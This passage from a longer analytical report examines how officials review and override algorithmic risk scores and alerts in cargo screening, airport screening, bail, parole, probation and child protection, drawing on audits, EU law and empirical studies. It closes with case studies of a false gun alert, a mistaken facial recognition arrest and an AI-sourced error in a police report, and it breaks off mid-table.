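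Of the 53 records, 52 did not name the person who approved the waiver. In an earlier audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010), CBP could not document what officers had done with 57 of 391 high-risk shipments, most of them from before it tightened its policy in May 2007. It blamed corrupted software, images it could no longer retrieve, and officers who had not recorded their work. It said that by February 2010 it would introduce a standard waiver form with the approving official's signature. Houston's managers may have signed such forms, and GAO found that units elsewhere kept approvals on paper or in emails, but an auditor who searched the database would not have found those approvals.

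### What CBP changed

Homeland Security Today's *CBP's Houston Seaport Needs Improved Documentation of High-Risk Shipment Waivers* reports that CBP accepted all three recommendations from the Houston review: oversight to make sure officers choose the right reason for a waiver, a menu option for the missing exception, and tighter control over who can approve waivers in the software. It also mentions an audit of rail cargo from Mexico and Canada, in which the inspector general could not tell whether officers had examined every high-risk shipment. Some officers had not used the mandatory targeting criteria.

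GAO's follow-up notes describe what CBP did about the four national recommendations:

| Problem | CBP's response |
|---|---|
| Undefined exceptions | A December 2015 policy with criteria for exceptions and a list of shipments that do not qualify |
| Misrecorded articulable reasons | From August 2015, a supervisor must approve each one inside the software |
| Small self-inspection samples | Larger samples and a new question about waived shipments |
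| Compliance measured by worksheet | From May 2016, a report for each port on high-risk shipments that arrived, had a waiver or had no recorded outcome |

The approval rule should prevent missing names, because approving a waiver and recording the approval are now the same step. With a report for each port, managers should see unanswered alerts within weeks rather than years. GAO was satisfied with these changes, but it based its judgment on CBP's new policies and software and did not draw a new sample of waivers. None of the changes requires officers to open any of the containers they have waived.

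### The passenger whom the rules had cleared

An official screening passengers may want to override the software and treat someone as higher risk, but lack the authority to do so. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015) describes such a case from June 29, 2014, involving the PreCheck lanes of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. Low-risk passengers get a lighter check in these lanes.

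TSA's risk rules cleared a former member of a domestic terrorist group for PreCheck. The traveler had spent years in prison for crimes that included murder and offenses involving explosives, and TSA would have refused a PreCheck application because of those convictions. The traveler had not applied, but since October 2013 TSA had also been using risk rules to give PreCheck to passengers who had never applied. The officer who checked the traveler's PreCheck boarding pass at the checkpoint recognized the traveler from media coverage.

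The officer verified the traveler's identity and told a supervisor, who told the officer to take no further action and to let the traveler through the PreCheck lane. The officer also asked a behavior detection officer to raise the matter with a senior manager. Under TSA's procedures, officers could increase screening if they had an "articulable belief" that someone might be a threat, based on observations they could explain. The officer took this to mean physical or verbal signs, which the traveler had not shown, and thought that only supervisors and behavior detection officers could redirect a passenger.

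The inspector general concluded that the officer had followed the procedures. The supervisor had the discretion to send the traveler to the standard lane but chose not to override the low rating. The report does not describe any incident on the flight, and the traveler may have posed no danger by then. But an upward override would have been justified by the agency's standards, since TSA's own membership rules treated the convictions as disqualifying, and the standard lane would have added a few minutes.

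TSA denied that its rules were at fault. It argued that if intelligence or law enforcement agencies had considered the traveler a threat to aviation, they would have put the traveler on a watchlist. It also pointed to extra checks in PreCheck lanes, such as dogs and random swabs for explosives. The inspector general replied that a person who is not on a watchlist is not necessarily low-risk. TSA did accept a recommendation to clarify when officers can move a passenger to the standard lane, and in November 2014 it issued guidance on articulable belief.

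Nobody filed an incident report on the case because the supervisor had decided to take no action. TSA deletes the vetting records for such trips within seven days of travel, so it could not show investigators how its software had assessed this passenger. The investigators learned of the case only because a whistleblower reported it to the US Office of Special Counsel, which passed it to DHS in October, more than three months after the flight. An analyst counting overrides in TSA's files would have found a low rating and a passenger who went through the matching lane, which looks like agreement.

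### What an audit trail must store

These audits suggest a list of what an agency has to keep if anyone is to check its overrides later:

| What to store | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| The score at the moment of the decision, with the inputs and the version of the rules | CBP counted shipments as high risk when their scores had risen only after release |
| The decision and its direction, including a decision to do nothing | Examined shipments looked the same as ignored ones |
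| Who decided and who approved | 52 of 53 Houston waivers had no approver's name |
| A reason from a list with definitions, plus the facts of the case | CBP could not separate standing exceptions from personal judgment |
| Requests to override that a superior refused | The passenger case left no incident report |
| The evidence that the reviewer checked, and the result | CBP could not show what had happened to 57 of 391 high-risk shipments |

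The time of each entry also matters because it can show whether a manager approved a waiver before the container left the port or filled in the form afterward. A required reason is useful only if somebody reads it, as the unexplained releases in ICE's detention records show.

An agency also has to keep every part of the record for a similar period. When the inspector general reviewed cargo records in 2010, DHS kept risk assessments for up to 15 years, and importers had to keep most of their entry documents for up to five years. CBP's policy required officers to keep the scanner image for only 30 days, unless the examination led to a seizure or a similar outcome. After a month, an auditor could see that the software had rated a container as dangerous but might not have the image the officer saw when clearing it.

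Keeping every record for years would intrude on the privacy of passengers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. In its 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice cut the storage period for ordinary passengers from five years to six months, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. An agency can protect privacy and still allow audits by deleting routine records quickly but keeping a short decision record whenever a reviewer overrides a score, asks to override it or receives a complaint. At TSA, the officer's report to the supervisor could have triggered the keeping of such a record. The agency would also have to keep a random sample of cases in which nobody objected, so that auditors could compare them with the overrides.

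### The duty of human review in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (C-817/19, 2022) also makes human review and its documentation a legal duty. A Belgian human rights group had challenged Belgium's law on airline passenger data. The court allowed governments to keep screening passengers automatically, but under strict conditions.

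National authorities must give reviewers clear criteria for checking each match, document the reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful, and apply the same practice to everyone without discrimination (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's result takes precedence. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court.

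Staff review only the people whom the software has flagged, and they can either confirm a match or reject it, which is a downward override. They are not required to look for dangerous passengers whom the software missed. Spanish police, by contrast, can raise VioGén ratings but not lower them, because Spain's rule is meant to protect women from attack, whereas the EU court was worried about innocent travelers.

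The court's ban on self-learning systems also helps keep human review meaningful. Its press release, reproduced by IEU Monitoring, describes these as systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. If nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, a reviewer cannot test the basis for the flag and the passenger cannot challenge it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends human oversight to many other uses of AI. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the result. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The TSA officer knew enough to see that the rating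 was wrong, but did not feel authorized to act on that knowledge.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for security uses in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in use by then must comply only once their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A police force that adopted a risk tool in 2025 could therefore keep using it unchanged until August 2030 without meeting Article 14.

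The act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses the security risk posed by a traveler or the risk that someone will commit a crime or become a victim of one, but it does not include cargo scoring. The act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple rule-based passenger system may fall outside Article 14. The court's requirement to review each match would still apply to such a system.

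### Can reviewers do what the law asks?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, co-author of the court experiments described earlier, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. He argues that such duties wrongly assume reviewers can tell good advice from bad. A right to override protects the public only if they can, and Green argues that the research shows they mostly cannot. They follow wrong advice, reject correct advice and add their own biases. Explanations and training have not reliably solved this.

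Green thinks the policies can be harmful as well as ineffective. If an agency can answer every criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, it no longer has to show that the tool is any good. When the tool makes a mistake, the blame falls on an employee who had little chance of catching it. EDRi made a similar complaint about the passenger data ruling. It argued that an error rate of five in six should have shown that automated analysis was unsuitable, but the court accepted the analysis on condition that people review the results.

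Green's conclusion is arguably too general, because reviewers' ability depends on the task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is very hard for anyone, but checking whether a passenger is the person named in an arrest warrant is much easier because the reviewer can compare dates of birth, passport numbers and photographs. In Germany in 2025, database matches like this outnumbered matches against suspicious patterns by about 50 to 1. Airport screeners also handled alarms better when they could see the contents of a bag clearly. Green's objection is much stronger for pattern matches, where a reviewer may have to decide whether an unusual route and a late booking suggest drug trafficking.

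Defenders of Article 14 can also fairly say that it requires developers and agencies to make reviewers able to catch errors, through better design, training and authority, rather than assuming they already can. But it does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, which may not be enough. The airport screeners who knew exactly how often their software was wrong still dismissed about half of its correct alarms.

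Human review can also have value even if it does not improve accuracy. A passenger who misses a flight because of a false match can ask a named official for reasons and take those reasons to a judge. The EU court linked review to the right to a legal remedy for this purpose. But this benefit depends on good records. In Houston, an importer could not have learned from the records who had decided on a waiver in 52 of 53 cases, because no name was given.

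Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before they adopt a tool. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the tool. This seems practical for ordinary government services, but security agencies would resist publishing the evidence, as CBP did with its waiver numbers, and they see too few real threats to measure how many their reviewers catch.

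Tests with invented cases can measure reviewers' errors. Airports already insert images of simulated explosives into screeners' work. CBP could similarly give targeters invented shipment files that all have high scores, only some of which have a harmless explanation that a targeter could discover. It could then measure needless caution by the share of harmless shipments that targeters send for examination, and wrongful downgrades by the share of suspicious ones they waive.

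## Whether overrides improve or worsen decisions

The best evidence on whether overrides are right comes from probation, parole, bail courts and child protection, not security screening. Agencies in those fields can usually find out what happened afterward, and bad outcomes are common enough to count. In a large study of US federal supervision, about 19 percent of people were arrested again within two years, whereas a reviewer at the hypothetical port would see a dangerous shipment only about once every six years. Security agencies also keep many results secret, as CBP does with its waiver counts.

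Some findings should still carry over to security screening. People count the same fact twice, overreact to a recent crime or spot a mistake in the data largely regardless of how rare the threat is. The share of overrides that prove right is much less likely to carry over. The tasks also differ, because a parole officer predicts what someone will do over several years, while a cargo targeter judges what is already inside a container. The evidence therefore applies better to immigration detention and police risk ratings than to cargo or passenger matching.

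### Selective labels

A court learns whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 defendants. An algorithm gives 800 of them a low score and recommends releasing them. The judge also releases 800 people, but not all the same ones:

| | Low score (800) | High score (200) |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | 700, of whom 70 offend or miss court | 100, of whom 50 offend or miss court |
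| **Detained** | 100, outcome unknown | 100, outcome unknown |

The judge has made 100 upward overrides, by detaining people with low scores, and 100 downward overrides, by releasing people with high ones. Of the 800 people released, 120 offended or missed court, including 50 of those with high scores. If the judge had followed the algorithm, the 100 low-scoring detainees would have been released instead of the 100 high-scoring people. If 10 of those detainees would have offended or missed court, the total would have been 80, and the overrides made outcomes worse. If 90 would have, the total would have been 160, and the overrides improved outcomes. The court's records are consistent with both. The outcomes of the 700 low-scoring people who went free are not a reliable guide to how the detainees would have behaved, because the judge may have had a good reason to detain them.

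Random assignment of cases can help, because it gives every judge a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a stricter colleague releases only 600 of 800 low-scoring defendants (75 percent), and 45 of those released (7.5 percent) offend or miss court. The first judge released 700 of 800 (87.5 percent), and 70 of them (10 percent) offended or missed court. Extending a straight line through these two results predicts a rate of 12.5 percent, or 100 people, if all 800 were released. That is 30 more than under the first judge, so about 30 of the 100 low-scoring defendants the judge detained would have offended or missed court, compared with 50 of the high-scoring defendants released instead. On this estimate, the overrides added 20 crimes or missed hearings. The estimate may be wrong, however, because the trend may not continue to a release rate that no judge has tried.

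Score cut-offs allow another comparison. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, a defendant with 13 points counted as moderate risk and one with 14 as high risk. Two such defendants are nearly alike, but judges received different advice about them. A sudden change in decisions between 13 and 14 points is therefore probably due to the label or the advice. The method can't show what would happen to people far from the cut-off.

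A software fault that displays the wrong score can also create a natural experiment, because researchers can later calculate the right score and check whether officials followed the displayed one or the facts of the case.

In cargo screening, outcomes are missing for downward overrides because nobody opens a waived container. Missing outcomes are less of a problem in probation and parole, for overrides in either direction, because everyone under supervision lives in the community and could be arrested. But closer supervision may itself change what people do.

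### Federal probation officers

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom US federal probation officers assessed between 2012 and 2017. The officers score each person on 15 factors, and the total places the person in one of four tiers that determine how closely the officer supervises them. An officer who thinks the tier is wrong can move the person to another with a supervisor's approval.

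Officers overrode the tier for 10.6 percent of people, and about 99 percent of these overrides were upward. The highest tier contained roughly 22,000 people, and officers lowered only 33 of them. Nearly half of all overrides applied a policy on people convicted of sex offenses, most of whom went straight to the highest tier. Another 13,228 were discretionary, meaning that the officer had to justify each one. The table shows how many of the people with discretionary overrides had a new arrest within two years:

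| Tier | By original tier | By tier after the override |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| **Low/moderate** | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| **Moderate** | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| **High** | 18.8% (only 32 people) | 21.7% |

The tiers' arrest rates differed less after the overrides, but they should have differed more if the officers had corrected the tool's mistakes. The AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy that researchers also used for VioGén, fell from 0.67 to 0.63. For all types of override together, it fell to 0.56, not much better than chance.

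Officers moved a quarter of the low-risk people with discretionary overrides up by two or three tiers, and they were not good at choosing whom to move furthest. General caution would not explain the change in AUC, because raising everyone by exactly one tier would have left the order of the tiers, and therefore the AUC, almost unchanged.

The reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides may explain this. They cited substance abuse in 25 percent of these overrides and criminal history in about 10 percent. Cohen and colleagues note that the tool already covers some of the most common reasons, so many officers were probably counting the same fact twice.

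The sex offense policy produced the worst ranking, with an AUC of 0.51, because it put nearly everyone in the same tier. However, these figures are based on arrests for any crime, and an agency worried about one particular crime might accept a poor ranking for crime in general.

Heavier supervision might also have prevented some arrests and made correct overrides look wrong. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted tiers. But the two rates had to match, since both count the same people and the same arrests. An earlier study of 58,524 people, which they cite, provides better evidence against the explanation. It found that people with overrides were arrested about as often as others in the same original tier. If the officers had important information that the tool lacked, the people they moved to a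 higher tier should have been arrested more often, unless the extra supervision prevented exactly enough crime to hide the difference.

Most of the other studies that Cohen and colleagues review also found that overrides were mainly upward and made predictions less accurate. In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent, more overrides were downward (144) than upward (93), and they also reduced accuracy. In Ohio's juvenile system, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

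All of these studies count only recorded overrides. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial risk tools in the United States and found that officers also changed scores informally through the answers they entered. In Virginia, for instance, a defendant who works 20 hours a week counts as employed. One officer said he did not care whether the job involved tax forms, so he could give a defendant working off the books a lower score than a stricter colleague would. If such choices are accurate, a researcher will credit the tool with predictions that partly reflect the officer's judgment.

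### Upward and downward changes on parole

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) compares the results of overrides that raised and lowered the supervision level of parolees in Georgia. Software there scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialized supervision. The study covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels.

| | Upward override | No override | Downward override |
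|---|---|---|---|
| **Parolees** | 941 | 6,157 | 1,254 |
| **New arrest within three years** | 55% | 62% | 63% |
| **Estimated effect of the override on new arrests** | 5.2 to 8.0 points lower | – | No significant change |

Georgia's officers overrode about a quarter of the recommendations near a boundary. They overrode downward more often than upward, the opposite of the federal pattern. One of the paper's tables swaps the numbers of upward and downward overrides, but its averages fit only the numbers used here.

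The estimated benefit of upward overrides is less certain than it looks. Assamidanov and Powell say they relied on the random assignment of officers to parolees, but they compared parolees who had an override with parolees who did not, and officers chose who got one. Comparing the parolees of officers who override often with those of officers who seldom do would have made better use of the random assignment.

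The researchers argue that the true benefit is probably larger, because officers tended to raise people with violent records, whom they presumably expected to reoffend. But these people were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drugs and property crimes, so they may have been less likely than others to be arrested again even without extra supervision. The estimate falls from 8.0 points with only demographic controls to 5.2 points with all controls, so differences between the groups explain at least some of the 8.0 points.

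Even if the benefit is real, it does not show that officers judged risk well. Closer supervision might reduce crime among parolees in general, in which case picking people at random would have done as much good. Crediting the officers' judgment would require a study showing that supervision helped the people they picked more than it would have helped others.

With all controls included, downward overrides were associated with an estimated fall of about 1 point in new arrests (95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.1). If the comparison is fair, officers saved staff time with little or no harm to public safety. This supports modest downgrades for people near a boundary, but it provides little evidence about more drastic ones, such as dropping supervision for someone with the highest score.

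If closer supervision prevents as many arrests as Assamidanov and Powell estimate for Georgia, some of the people whom federal officers moved to a higher risk tier could have been riskier than their scores implied and still have had ordinary arrest rates. The federal data are therefore good evidence that the new tiers did not match later arrests, but weaker evidence that officers misjudged people.

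### The judges who do better than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) provides the strongest test of discretion. It covers bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where cases are assigned almost at random. The judges saw a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain, and they overrode the recommendation in both directions.

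A judge may override an algorithm because they disagree with it about who is dangerous, or only because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues used the extrapolation described above to compare each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. With the release rate fixed, each low-scoring person a judge detains is matched by a higher-scoring person the judge releases. The comparison therefore tests upward and downward overrides together and cannot show which kind did more harm.

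On average, the judges' overrides increased the rate of crimes and missed hearings by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. They were no stricter or more lenient than their colleagues and had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

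The two groups of judges seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained a second model to imitate each group using only the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so the unrecorded information they used was helpful. The other judges did worse than the model that imitated them, which suggests that the unrecorded details mostly misled them.

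*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, describes research that added details from case reports. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or violent charges involving an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

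Kentucky's tool added 2 points for defendants without a verified local address where they had lived for a year, enough to move someone from moderate to high risk. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients return to court when the organization helps them. The score does not account for this help, so knowing that a defendant has it could justify a judge's decision to downgrade the risk level.

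The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges largely ignored such cases. The change fits the theory that fear of blame causes upward overrides, although a vivid crime might also make a judge overestimate the danger. Under either explanation, the extra detentions were probably mistakes, because misconduct rates had not detectably changed.

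There were only 62 judges, so the better group contains about six people, and what distinguishes them may not distinguish good reviewers elsewhere. But the result explains how overrides can be harmful on average even though some officials make them well. An agency could use test cases, such as the planted bomb images at airports, to identify its best and worst reviewers, then give the best more discretion and the worst less.

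### When the score itself is wrong

The strongest case for discretion comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county began giving hotline staff, who decide whether to investigate, a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports of possible neglect or abuse. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more.

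A fault then caused some database searches to return zeros, so the software could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. The county did not fix the fault until February 2019, and the staff did not know about it, according to Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022).

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the staff should have seen. For reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they found:

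| Displayed score | Staff investigated | Investigated cases in which the family then received services |
|---|---|---|
| **Too low** | Almost 60% | More than half |
| **Correct or too high** | About 30% | 15% |

The staff treated the underestimated cases as riskier than their displayed scores, in effect overriding the scores upward, and the later decisions to provide services suggest that they were often right to do so. If they had followed the scores, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low, they investigated the highest-risk cases as often as when the score was correct.

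They were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. Except in the top range, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as cases with correct scores. When the software wrongly required a supervisor's approval to close a case, they investigated 57 percent of the time. In a fuller analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found signs that this requirement had led to commission errors. The wrongly flagged cases seemed less likely than similar ones to need services, but there were only 41 of them, too few to be sure.

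The fault was not a true experiment because it mostly affected families with a history, for whom the real number was higher than the false zero. Their cases may have sounded more serious on the phone, and Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have been responding to such differences. The selective labels problem also remains, because nobody knows which uninvestigated families would have received services after an investigation.

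The staff were also correcting an unusually easy kind of mistake. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's real records, which contained the history the software had missed. The study is good evidence that people can catch faulty data if they have the original records, but it does not show that they can improve on a tool that has the right data. Most overrides in bail, parole and probation would have to do that to be worthwhile. In security screening, the closest equivalent is a targeter who can check the shipping documents behind a score, unlike a border officer who sees only an alert.

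De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the staff did well because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this and found that senior staff investigated more often and followed the score less closely than newer colleagues. They found no evidence that senior staff were better at correcting wrong scores.

### Racial differences in overrides

The best-known evidence that officials override scores differently by race comes from research on bail in Kentucky. From June 2011, state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright found that judges overrode this recommendation and set money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

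Cheng and Chouldechova explain that these overrides were only one source of the racial gap. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the lenient recommendation more often, which would produce a gap even if each judge treated all defendants alike. As for the overrides themselves, Megan Stevenson, who has also studied the reform, told The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. That is selective adherence, but comparing defendants with equal scores can't rule out that judges were responding to other facts in the cases.

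Angelova and colleagues come closer to showing which overrides were wrong, because they estimated how often white and non-white defendants would offend or miss court if released. Among defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct, judges who did worse than the algorithm widened the racial gap in release, while those who did better generally narrowed it. The less accurate judges were therefore not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

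In Allegheny County, human decisions reduced the gap that the tool would have produced on its own. The table gives the share of reports that staff investigated, or would have investigated if they had simply taken the highest scores:

| | At least one Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the tool** | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| **Staff using the tool** | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
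| **Tool alone (simulated)** | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the score differently by race. The smaller racial gap came from the other information staff used. It is unclear whether the decisions that narrowed the gap were more accurate, because the study does not establish how many children in each group were in danger.

In federal probation, white people were more likely to have their risk raised. By the study's figures, officers made discretionary overrides for about 6.3 percent of white people and 4.8 percent of Black people, and nearly all were upward. This comparison does not adjust for risk, and people with low scores have more room to move up. In Georgia, Black parolees made up 58 percent of the people near a boundary and 65 percent of those whose risk officers raised. The direction of the racial difference varies between agencies,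 so an agency can't assume from Kentucky's results which group its own staff will treat more harshly.

### Whether judges rely on scores too much

In a March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk tools. Judges often override the tools, which have had at most modest effects on their decisions. In Kentucky, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the new recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, whereas it should have increased if judges were growing complacent.

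The review also describes the first randomized field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time and made about as many errors in each direction as judges without the tool. The researchers estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, by recommending cash bail for more people who did not need it. Replacing the judges with the algorithm would have been a mistake in that court, unlike in the one that Angelova and colleagues studied, so whether people should override a tool depends on how good the tool is as well as how good they are.

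These averages could still hide over-reliance in particular cases. Both the review and Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Shawn Bushway and colleagues on Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges became more lenient toward violent offenders when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

Kentucky's judges also responded to advice that gave them no new information. They had seen risk levels before June 2011, and the law added only a recommendation and a duty to consider the levels. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Her earlier figure of 50 percent included the effect of judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. Lenient bail also rose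 by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors. Judges can see that such people are low-risk without software, so the recommendation probably changed what judges were willing to do rather than what they believed.

This influence is not necessarily over-reliance, because the judges may have been too strict before. But it means that frequent overrides do not prove independence, since judges can reject many recommendations and still be influenced by them, as ICE officers were when their tool stopped recommending release. The review also covers mostly American courts, where judges have much more freedom to disagree than ICE officers do, so its finding is weak evidence that over-reliance is rare among security staff.

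## Individual cases of failed review

Studies of bail and probation average over thousands of decisions, so they rarely show what an official saw or believed when making a particular one. Investigators of a single failure can sometimes reconstruct this almost minute by minute. Some of the systems below produce an alert, a possible match or a written answer instead of a risk score, but in each case people had to decide what to do with the output.

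### A canceled alert that still brought armed police

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside the school with teammates and holding a bag of chips. Omnilert, software that searches images from the school system's 9,500 cameras for guns, raised an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gave this timeline:

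| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **7:04 p.m.** | Omnilert sends the alert |
| **7:05–7:06 p.m.** | Two school safety managers and a police department official review it and cancel it |
| **7:17 p.m.** | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| **7:23 p.m.** | The first officer arrives |

The three reviewers made a correct downward override within two minutes. Eleven minutes later the principal, who did not know about the override, made a commission error by acting on the original alert. Police drew their guns on Allen, who was unarmed.

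Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quoted the findings. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could miss the cancellation notice. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

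Principals were supposed to receive alerts for information only and to work with the central safety office, which decides whether to call the police. Fifteen people received this alert, five from the school system and 10 from the police department. If each recipient had an independent 2 percent chance of missing a cancellation and raising the alarm, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one would do so. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts and have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the same thing.

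The times are well documented, but school staff could not produce attendance logs for the training. They told investigators that administrators had attended in-person sessions before the software went live.

People still disagree about what set off the alert. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race. That argument is weak because software can make more mistakes about one group without having race as an input. To test for this, an investigator would have to compare false alert rates for students of different races, but this comparison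 would not show whether race affected the principal's decision.

### A wrong match that detectives accepted

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighboring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a facial recognition program. It returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, as a possible lead.

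The two police departments treated the match very differently. West Fargo's detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their city. They also shared the match with Fargo police at Fargo's request, and a Fargo detective sought a warrant for Lipps's arrest. US marshals arrested her on July 14.

Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said at a press conference that part of the mistake was his detectives' assumption that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance photos (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). West Fargo had searched only with the photo on the card, and a thief can put anybody's photo on a fake card. So even if the software was right that the card showed Lipps, she was not necessarily the woman in the bank.

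The detectives were wrong about what had gone into the search, so the usual warning that facial recognition is sometimes inaccurate might not have helped them. The Fargo Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, comes closer to addressing this problem. It instructs officers to submit all the images from an incident and to document each request in the investigative report.

Lipps spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota. According to Prairie Public (2026), Fargo police say they did not know she was in the local jail until December 5, five weeks after she arrived. Her lawyer told them about her alibi on December 12, and they interviewed her a week later. Bank records supported her account that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. This alibi was a decisive "broken leg" fact, and the prosecutor, the judge and the detective agreed to drop the charges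 on December 23.

Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of Lipps's time in the Tennessee jail also involved probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the match does not account for the whole detention.

The Fargo police kept such poor records that they at first named the wrong source for the match. They said detectives had used a tool from a state intelligence center and corrected this only later, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*.

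Lipps sued the city and the lead detective for $10 million in September 2026, and the parties now dispute what else the detectives did before seeking the warrant. Her complaint alleges that the detective had no other evidence against her and presented the match as a positive identification, and that she does not look like the woman in the surveillance footage. In their answer, described in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city and the detective deny this and say that investigators also used other methods. They admit that the department had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. Her account would make this a severe case of automation bias, while the city's would mean that the detectives checked the match but their checks failed, which would be harder to prevent.

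### False information that suited a conclusion

In the autumn of 2025, West Midlands Police assessed the risk of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force presented its assessment to a Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds. On October 16 the group advised that no visiting fans should get tickets. For a further meeting on October 24, the force gave the group a written report, which mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

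Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the affair for the home secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, gave preliminary findings and listed eight inaccuracies in the report. Most concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax:

| What the force wrote | What Cooke found |
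|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer had hearing loss |

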